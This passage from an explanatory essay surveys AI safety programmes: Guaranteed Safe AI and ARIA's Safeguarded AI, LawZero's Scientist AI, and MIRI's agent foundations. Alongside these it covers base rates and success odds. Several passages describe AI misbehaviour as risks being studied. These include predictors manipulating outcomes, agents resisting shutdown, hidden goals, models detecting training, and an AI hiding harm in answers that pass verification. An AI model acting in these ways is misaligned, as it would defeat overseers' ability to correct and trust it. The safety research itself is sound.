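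A fair test of AMI's promise would be whether its models become the leading method for controlling robots or industrial processes and, for several years, stay ahead of models that learned mainly from text and pictures. There may be little to measure for a while. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that companies in this field, including AMI, say almost nothing about their planned products.

Arlequin AI, a Paris company, raised €28 million in September 2026 for what it calls topological neural networks. Tech.eu's *Arlequin AI lands €28M to scale topological neural network technology* (2026) dates the company's founding to 2024. These networks are meant to learn from relationships among several things at once. An ordinary network diagram of suspects records who met whom in pairs, so it can look the same whether three people met together or two at a time. A topological network can represent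 the joint meeting as a single object.

In *Arlequin AI raises €28M to build novel AI models*, Dotson (2026) lists counterterrorism, fraud and money laundering among the intended uses. The company says its models will need much less computation and will let investigators trace a conclusion back to the evidence. Arlequin has to beat transformers, the networks behind most language models, although Dotson calls those networks "graph-based" when contrasting them with Arlequin's. Arlequin would succeed if, on the same case files, its models found more real connections than a transformer without raising more false alarms, and at lower cost. This is a narrower promise than most in the table, so it is easier to keep.

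Metis Reasoning, a London company that came out of stealth in October 2026, has made the boldest claim. Its co-founder Thore Graepel, who helped build AlphaGo, told Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, that this kind of system could eventually "replace all existing AI systems". According to Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, the system keeps an explicit record of what it knows and how certain it is, and a separate part admits a new claim only if the evidence supports it. The system then chooses the next step that will reduce its uncertainty most. For example, if eight explanations are equally likely, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields one bit of information on average, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits.

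MYCIN also kept its knowledge separate from the engine that reasoned with it, and its builders found that supplying that knowledge took a lot of work. Graepel plans to use neural networks to interpret language and images, which could remove much of that work. He says that Metis has a working prototype and expects outsiders to be able to test a sturdier version within three to six months, or between January and April 2027. The company has published no independent benchmarks. A good test of whether the answers come from the record would be to correct one entry and see whether only the conclusions that depend on it change. To support its larger claim, Metis would also have to match the best language models on ordinary work.

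### How well people have forecast technology

Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, it found that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time, but about 80% of those about computers and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) likewise found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate, though accuracy differed markedly between information technology and technology meant to have physical effects.

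Those forecasters mostly predicted that a capability would arrive, not which method would provide it. Predictions about AI itself have been worse. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates were much like non-experts', and more than a third of the predicted dates were about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made.

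Errors have come from both camps. Lenat repeatedly postponed the date when Cyc would learn by reading, and Vapnik was wrong about neural networks in 2005. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, but Marcus wrote in 2022 that it had not replaced a single one. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, and the best model reached 50%. Such underestimates are a problem for challengers, who tend to plan against the incumbent's current performance.

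A reference class is meant to correct for this sort of misjudgement. Daniel Kahneman describes working with a team in Israel on a school textbook that they expected to finish in about two years but that took eight. During the project, he asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but had just predicted about two years for their own book without thinking of those teams.

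Controlled evidence also supports using comparable past cases, though the gains are modest. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics in which some participants received about an hour of training that included looking for comparable past cases. Their forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained participants. In project management, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference-class forecasts with two standard methods on real projects, and the reference-class forecasts were the most accurate for both cost and duration.

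The method works best with many similar cases and an outcome that nobody disputes. Bent Flyvbjerg, who did the most to bring it into public planning, drew on 258 transport projects, each with an estimated and a final cost. The record of principled alternatives has ten cases, and reasonable people could label several of them differently.

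## Safety programmes that rest on a principled design

Some AI safety researchers use theory more to find grounds for trusting a system in untested situations than to improve its performance. They have taken three main approaches. Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI want a mathematical guarantee for each system, the builders of Scientist AI want a predictor without goals, and researchers in agent foundations want to understand goal-directed systems before anyone builds a powerful one.

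### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that conditions will stay the same. A self-driving car may have a good record until other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

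Their proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. The AI can be any system, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

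Suppose an AI controls the drain of a 100-litre chemical tank, and the specification is that the tank must not overflow. In the world model, up to 5 litres flow in each minute and an open drain removes 8. The AI opens the drain for a minute whenever the level is above 90 litres. If the level is 90 or less, it can rise to 95 at most. If it is between 90 and 95, the drain is open, so it falls by at least 3. A tank that starts at or below 95 litres therefore never rises above 95.

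That proof is about the model, and a real pump can fail and flood the tank. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, the specification will hold for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance per minute that the model is wrong | Guaranteed chance of no overflow in 1,000 minutes | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | practically 0 |
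| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.5% |

These figures are conservative, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overflow. But the guarantee depends heavily on ε, which has to come from experience with pumps and pipes because no proof can supply it. There may be no such experience for a kind of harm that has never happened.

### Specifying the real world

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and rules against collisions are routine in robotics. Doing the same for a general assistant is much harder. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, somebody would have to define harm and model what each user might do with each answer. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which nobody has.

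Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications on a scale from 0, for no specification, to 7, for a complete account of everything people might want. They rank world models on a separate scale, where a black-box simulator is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one verified against the laws of physics is at level 4. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

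Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough for those guarantees to hold in the real world.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave several replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

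This last argument is the weakest. An AI can succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, without a model that people could read. It also needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. The point about explicit assumptions is stronger, but it doesn't show that a useful guarantee is achievable.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The proposed solution is to list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and have the verifier check every case, as the tank proof covered every inflow up to 5 litres. This method is sound, but the longer the list, the fewer actions it can prove safe, because somebody could misuse almost any advice.

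Writing the world model would take about as much work as Cyc's builders faced. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of it as probabilistic programs, which people would then inspect. The bottleneck would then be checking the programs rather than writing them.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 proposal's lead author. The plan had three parts: building tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; training AI to use those tools; and developing applications in areas such as energy grids.

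Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would also persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would let an AI act only after verifying that it met a safety specification.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning effort. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general models would probably soon acquire most of the skills the specialised effort was meant to develop. Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that the programme would choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and they did.

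Dalrymple's forecast was right. Within a year, general models were writing Lean proofs millions of lines long. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the verification tools. Large-scale learning had thus made the programme's specialised learning effort unnecessary and its logical tools more useful.

The programme's purpose also changed. Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, judged in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open internet.

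DARPA's HACMS programme is a good precedent. It used formally verified software, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), and the software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But seL4 had only about 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI could greatly reduce that effort.

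Ammann describes tools designed for AI agents rather than people. Many agents would work in parallel on a shared database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. They would also search for certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until a system settles. If a controller halves an error x at each step, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the error must shrink towards zero. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI might find one and a small, trusted program could check it.

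As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification become the main danger, so part of the programme aims to help people write and audit specifications. Another part concerns who decides which risks are acceptable.

The programme ends in 2027, and a verified firewall would be valuable even if it produced nothing else. But a firewall would not settle the original question of whether a powerful general AI can be put under a mathematical guarantee. The new plan also relies on such AI, and Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

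### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had proposed it that February as an alternative to AI agents. Bengio thinks that today's training gives models goals that nobody intended, because they learn to imitate people, who want things such as survival, and developers then reward them for answers that users like.

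The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of which words come next.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor's target as a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities after updating on all the data. As in Bayesian program induction, the prior favours short explanations. The predictor is a neural network that developers would train by gradient descent to approximate this posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly.

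#### Claims and facts

Before training, a process called contextualization would sort all the data into two kinds. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the output of computer programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. A Flat Earth Society page saying that the Earth accelerates upward is then good evidence that the society made the claim, but very weak evidence that the claim is true.

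Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a company's press office would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. A press release making the claim should raise its probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If three press offices with the same habits made the claim independently, the probability would be 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.6³), or about 77%. If two of them had copied the first, it would still be 60%, but a model that imitates text learns mainly that the claim is common.

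A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for the data. When somebody has claimed x, these statements must include "x is true", so that the predictor estimates the probability that the claim is true. The predictor does the same for every other proposed statement, and people can read the resulting chain of reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but provide no algorithm for it, although everything else depends on it. It also may not work outside science. Politics and everyday life contain few verified facts, so the network might never learn what the factual form of a statement means there and might fall back on what people usually say. They reply that the Explainer gives the network practice in every subject, and that true explanations should be favoured because one fact can explain many separate claims. They present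 this as an assumption that needs testing.

#### Training without rewards for consequences

A predictor could develop an incentive to manipulate people if training rewarded it for predictions that came true. LawZero compares this to a World Cup footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. Scientist AI is therefore trained on a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its answers cannot influence that training. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by comparing their performance after release. They can add new observations to the data only for a later training run.

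The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a guardrail uses those forecasts. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. The surrounding software compares that risk with the risk of saying nothing and withholds the answer because the difference is too large.

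#### The safety bound

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar loss, and the result is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

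The proof is short. Training multiplies the dangerous share of each band by at most C, so each share is at most C × R afterwards. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

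Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the assumption matters a great deal, because a neural network uses the same weights for every answer. One mistaken generalisation, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the share would then be 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that broad errors would tend to raise the loss and move a predictor into another band, but R is the worst share in any band, so moving the predictor doesn't remove it from the calculation.

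They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. This is plausible for deliberate rewards, but training also changes a network's behaviour in many ways that nobody selected for. Experiments are needed to find out how often these changes would be dangerous.

The theorem also depends on a good definition of the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think the guardrail can work with an imperfect one. They also assume that an ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail. The result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes from lack of data, several predictors working together, or agents built on top of a predictor.

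#### Hidden goals and causes

In an online discussion of the 2025 proposal, raymond d objected that a powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form hypotheses about itself. Something equivalent to a lasting goal could then arise wherever its picture of the world did not match reality, even if all its predictions were accurate. The 2026 paper accepts that a goal-seeking process could form inside the network, but argues that the process would have to either appear in the Explainer's readable reasoning or maintain a coordinated pattern of errors. The argument therefore depends again on C and R.

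Other critics doubt that a system can learn causes without acting, since the same records can fit several causal diagrams, as with the hospital data on severity and treatment. This objection is weaker, because people have already run many experiments and the predictor can learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues also rule out explanations in which a cause comes after its effect. However, the predictor could not run new experiments itself, so it might learn more slowly than a system that can.

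#### Tests and funding

One proposed experiment is to search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the search could not prove the claim. Researchers can't measure R in the low-loss bands that matter most by sampling random networks, because these almost never reach the loss of a trained one. Another proposal is to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's. The full design would start training from scratch, to avoid carrying over behaviour from a language model.

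LawZero's *Research* page lists one finished experiment, on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could learn to answer, often perfectly. One kind of disturbance resembles a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. That matters for safety, but it does not test the predictor. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

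The programme is no longer short of money for research. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the funding will help pay for an office in Berlin and a Canadian computing partnership. But in April 2026 Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that matching the leading models would cost billions. Critics worry that such a model will arrive too late to matter.

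Bengio proposes starting with a guardrail that monitors other companies' agents, since the guardrail would not need to do everything those agents can. Later, he wants to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would most probably achieve a user's goal safely. He told Wiblin that similar mathematics could cover this later step, but the 2026 theorem does not.

### Agent foundations

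From about 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, took a more basic approach and looked for the missing theory of agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compared AI alignment to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone has worked out calculus or gravity. In his analogy, more test flights would not help much, because the engineers would not know what they were trying to calculate.

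The existing theory described an agent that stands outside its world and has unlimited time to think. A real agent is part of the world it has to predict and is smaller than that world. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI called this the problem of embedded agency. Bengio and colleagues cite their work because the predictor is also part of its world, so its answers can change the events it predicts.

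MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so such a reasoner can't assign a 10% probability to the statement that a distant digit of π is 7. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that can assign such probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market, where a contract pays $1 if a statement turns out to be true. If contracts on a long series of statements cost 20 cents each and half the statements prove true, a trader who buys them all makes an average profit of 30 cents on each. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses, which means the price in this example must move towards 50 cents.

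Many good properties follow from that one condition, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the limit of infinite time.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent that would let people switch it off, but none of the designs they examined met all their requirements. An agent that earns points for finishing a task has an incentive to stop people from using the switch. Giving it just as many points for shutting down removes that incentive, but leaves it with no incentive to keep the switch working or to build it into any new agent it creates.

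Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, started the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. It applies the mathematics that produced guarantees for kernel methods to agents. The usual measure is regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy would have done. Ordinary proofs about regret assume the agent can try everything, which is unsafe if some mistakes, called traps, are irreversible. In 2019 Kosoy proved that an agent can avoid traps and still learn to act almost optimally if it can hand decisions to an adviser. The adviser must never fall into a trap and must sometimes choose the best action.

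Kosoy and Alexander Appel then studied agents in worlds too complex for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave some probabilities open, and the agent judges each action by its worst-case expected result. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%, and a bet pays £10 if it rains and loses £4 if it does not. The worst case is a 30% chance of rain, which gives an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = £0.20, so the agent accepts. If the possible loss is £5, the worst-case result is −£0.50 and the agent refuses.

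Dalrymple and colleagues list Kosoy's work among the ways to model people without guessing probabilities for everything they might do. It is also relevant to Scientist AI, whose theory assumes that at least one of the available explanations is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that language and computer code can express any known scientific model. But even if the right explanation can be expressed, it may be much too complicated for a real network to use. Kosoy's theory addresses this situation. So far, the proofs in infra-Bayesianism cover simple, idealised problems, and nobody has built a competitive AI system on it.

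Critics of agent foundations question whether a theory of ideal agents will apply to neural networks, which developers train rather than derive from a theory. Its defenders reply that any sufficiently capable system will face the same problems, however people build it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research, but the next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, partly because of a very favourable review of logical induction.

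MIRI itself became pessimistic. In 2020 it reported that a separate set of research projects, begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, had largely failed. In 2024 it said that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would prioritise policy and public communication. Its agent foundations team left later that year to continue independently. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, which would also give theorists more time.

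## What the base rate implies for those safety programmes

The chance that a principled alternative will take a lasting lead is roughly 9%, judging by the record. How much that figure matters to a safety programme depends on what its researchers need theory for. They may want to replace learned systems, train them towards a different objective, check their outputs, or explain how they work. Only those who want to replace learned systems are betting on a lasting lead, as the backers of Cyc and kernel methods did.

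| Use of theory | Example | What has to keep up with large-scale learning | How far the 9% applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace learned systems | MIRI's private research from 2017 | The whole system | Fully |
| Train them differently | Scientist AI | The retrained model | Partly |
| Check their outputs | Guaranteed Safe AI | World models, specifications and proofs | Little |
| Explain them | Interpretability, most of agent foundations | The explanations | Hardly at all |

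### Four uses of theory

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares says the private research aimed at new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent. By then, he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Soares thought they were moving too slowly for a field with a deadline, but he did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The project was too secret to qualify for the count. Adding it as an eleventh failure would only lower the ten-case estimate from 8.3% (1/12) to 7.7% (1/13).

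Dalrymple and colleagues mention a milder kind of replacement, proposed by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that would swap neural networks, or important parts of them, for ordinary software that a computer can verify. An AI would write the software, or automated tools would extract it from a trained network. Learning would still find the solution, so the 9% is probably too pessimistic for this version.

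Scientist AI would be a neural network trained by gradient descent, so its closest precedents are diffusion models and the many proposed changes to the Transformer. Diffusion models show that a training task derived from theory can succeed. Most of the Transformer changes made no meaningful difference to performance, which would be an acceptable result for a change meant to improve safety. But Scientist AI is a much larger change, because it rules out rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on premises separate from their safety argument, and those premises still need testing.

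Guaranteed Safe AI can use whichever model is best, because the proof can cover the system around the model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by Nora Ammann, describes black-box simplex, in which a simple backup program takes over before the main AI can do anything irreversible. The 100-litre chemical tank illustrates this. Up to 5 litres flow in each minute, and the open drain removes 8. At 95 litres or less, the AI can take any action for a minute, because the level cannot pass 100. Above 95, the backup opens the drain and the level falls by at least 3 litres a minute. The proof that the tank never overflows therefore uses no facts about the AI.

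Modelling an AI's surroundings may be easier than understanding the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. The record of proof checkers is also encouraging. The main limit is the range of uses the approach can cover. Ammann thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains, which people understand well, but not chatbots.

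Researchers who want to explain learned systems do not have to outperform a rival system. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned, as a "big, risky bet". The company hopes this work will eventually allow something like a code review of a model. *The Sweet Lesson* suggests a related job for mathematicians, working out what a training or oversight method would produce with unlimited computation. If the method is a debate between two AI assistants, they would ask whether honesty wins when the debate runs long enough, and experimenters would test whether real models behave that way.

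MIRI's published theories, such as logical induction, also count as explanations, as long as nobody tries to build a competitive system from them. An explanation can still fail because it comes too late or describes the wrong thing. The neural tangent kernel, for instance, exactly describes only a simplified network.

### A formula for success

For a programme that needs developers to adopt a new design, three chances matter. Let c be the chance that the design becomes competitive in time, s the chance that it is safe if developers use it, and k the chance that they accept it even though it is weaker. They will use the design if it catches up, or if it fails to catch up and they accept it anyway, so the chance of success is

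s[c + (1 − c)k]

With c = 0.09 from the record and s = 0.8, the results are:

| k | Success by catching up | Success by acceptance of a weaker system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 0% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 36.4% | 43.6% |

The values of s and k are illustrations, since nobody has measured either. Because c and k enter the formula in the same way, acceptance matters more only when k is larger than c. But k has more room to grow, because a law could raise it quickly. If k stayed at 0.1, c would have to reach 0.49, more than five times the base rate, to give the same 44%.

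The formula also doesn't show that k depends on how much weaker the safer system is and how many developers have to agree. Developers are more likely to accept a slightly weaker system than a nearly useless one. If five developers have to agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of accepting the safer design, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in 2016 that even a few who broke such an agreement might overtake the rest. In May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which is evidence for a low k.

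Some features of Guaranteed Safe AI could raise its chance of success. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, but could reuse a specification and the tools for checking it. If these cost £50 million to create and £1 million to apply to each model, the cost per model would be £6 million for ten models and £1.5 million for a hundred. Rival companies or countries could also check one another's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible.

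Developers may also adopt verification for their own reasons. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies are eager for hard new training tasks, and that proofs give feedback a model can't easily cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones. If verification improves their models, developers don't have to accept a weaker system to use it. The drawback is that, as Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, most research that helps people direct AI probably also helps them make it more capable.

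The value of s is also somewhat doubtful, because an AI could hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, a choice that carries one bit of information. But most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, and choosing among 1,024 of them could carry 10 bits. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

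### Is this the right record?

Backers promoted most of the earlier alternatives for their capability rather than their safety. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet standards like those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, with developers responsible for showing that a potentially dangerous system is safe. An airliner doesn't have to be the fastest to be certified, so a count of which methods performed best may look like the wrong evidence.

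If regulators imposed such a standard, k would be close to 1 and the 9% would hardly matter. Without one, the record is more relevant than it looks, because several of the old approaches promised benefits besides capability. MYCIN offered reasoning that doctors could inspect, inductive logic programming offered readable rules, and kernel methods came with limits on their errors. Most users of kernel methods gave up those guarantees once neural networks became more accurate. This is about the best historical evidence on k and it is discouraging, although errors such as mislabelling a photograph do far less harm than the failures that worry safety researchers.

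A better reason to doubt the 9% is that AI can now do work that was impractical to do by hand. Ammann concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI needs people to produce formal models and specifications much faster than before, but expects AI to make this possible. Ammann also denies that Sutton's bitter lesson rules out the approach. In Ammann's reading, the lesson is about hand-coded rules of thumb, whereas an AI that helps write formal models gets its ability from learning and search.

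Ammann was right that AI would help with proofs. The defence cites a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and general models have since written Lean proofs of millions of lines. But Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann was answering, had already granted this. He thought modelling the world and specifying what counts as safe would be harder, and that if this took a superintelligent AI, the help would come too late. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agreed, calling most of the plan immature or "essentially vaporware", but thought AI could really help secure software.

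Ammann's proposal for screening DNA shows what a workable specification might look like and what it would miss. A program could compare each protein that a virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, that is 30,000 comparisons. The program would not need to predict exactly how ill the virus would make a particular person, which nobody can do. The screen would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts in exchange for a guarantee against infection. It would not catch a gene for a poison that harms people in some other way, so somebody would have to think of that danger and write another rule.

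Ammann does not want AI to write world models unsupervised, since a mistaken or deceptive AI could introduce errors, so human auditing would remain the bottleneck. Even so, AI can help with proofs, and the programmes that check outputs benefit most from this. Such help probably improves the odds of replacement too, but we can't tell from past cases by how much, because none of them had it. If it raised c from 0.09 to 0.25, with k at 0.1, the chance of success would rise from 14% to 26%.

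### Small chances and portfolios

Ammann claims only that Guaranteed Safe AI is worth serious investment, not that it will definitely work. If the alternative is a catastrophe, a 14% chance of preventing it is worth a great deal. But the same argument can be made for every other safety project, so the stakes alone can't show which one deserves the money. Funders need to know how much each extra pound improves the odds of preventing a catastrophe.

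By that measure, ARIA's £59 million programme is fairly easy to defend. It costs less than developing one leading model, and a verified firewall would be useful on its own. A Scientist AI that matched the leading models would cost billions, so a small chance of success justifies building one less easily than it justifies paying for the early experiments. MIRI made a similar comparison in 2020. Trying to rescue its private project left less time to find a more promising one, so its research leaders shifted much of their effort to the search.

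Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that ranges from tests that take little effort to ambitious guarantees, because nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive and some protection has to be ready at any time. Anthropic also favours a portfolio, but organises it around how hard the problem might be. Existing methods may nearly suffice, a large research effort may be necessary, or safety may be essentially unsolvable. In the last case, the company says its role would be to gather the evidence and warn others.

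A mix of projects helps only if they can fail for different reasons. If one has a 14% chance of success and another 30%, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.86 × 0.7, or 40%. If both need developers to accept weaker systems, developers' refusal could make both fail, and the combined chance could be little better than 30%. Pairing a replacement project with interpretability research is therefore more useful than pairing it with another replacement project.

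### If learned systems cannot be made safe

Soares thinks that without a "science of artificial minds", humanity's prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are quite dim. If he is right, the poor record of the alternatives is no reason to prefer learned systems. Suppose a replacement project has a 14% chance of success, however many of its predecessors failed. It is a better choice than a leading learned system with a 5% chance of being safe, but a worse choice than one with a 60% chance. We can't use the base rate to decide which of those two figures is closer to the truth, because it measures how often methods came to lead the field and doesn't measure their safety.

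Christiano made the best-known case for working on learned systems anyway. In 2016 he used the word "prosaic" for advanced AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and argued that aligning such AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He thought researchers could start at once, because most of the details they did not yet know would make little difference. Much of what they learned would also apply to other designs, which would probably share some of the same techniques. He added that alignment work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, when there is the least time for a new theory to replace current methods.

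He also answered those who thought the task impossible. Showing that nobody can solve a problem means ruling out every method anyone might try, which is very hard, and he had seen no argument that came close. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a modern version of the case. It assumes that learning and search with ever more computation will remain the dominant approach until at least about 2030, because of the approach's track record, its lead in expertise and investment, and the lack of a mature rival. This is close to using the base rate to decide what to work on, which is sounder than treating it as evidence that learned systems are safe. The paper acknowledges that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate if another approach took over.

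Success with today's models may be weak evidence of success on the harder problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that people could still oversee the models of its time by reading what they did. That stops working when a system's actions are too complex for its overseers to understand and its mistakes are too subtle for them to catch.

People who distrust both learned systems and their replacements can ask for more time, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* did when it called for an international halt. Christiano, who worked on prosaic alignment, had thought that AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence that it was impossible before they seriously considered a different approach or that kind of coordination. Research on aligning learned systems could therefore help even if it failed, because a well-documented failure might persuade developers to accept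 a weaker but safer design.
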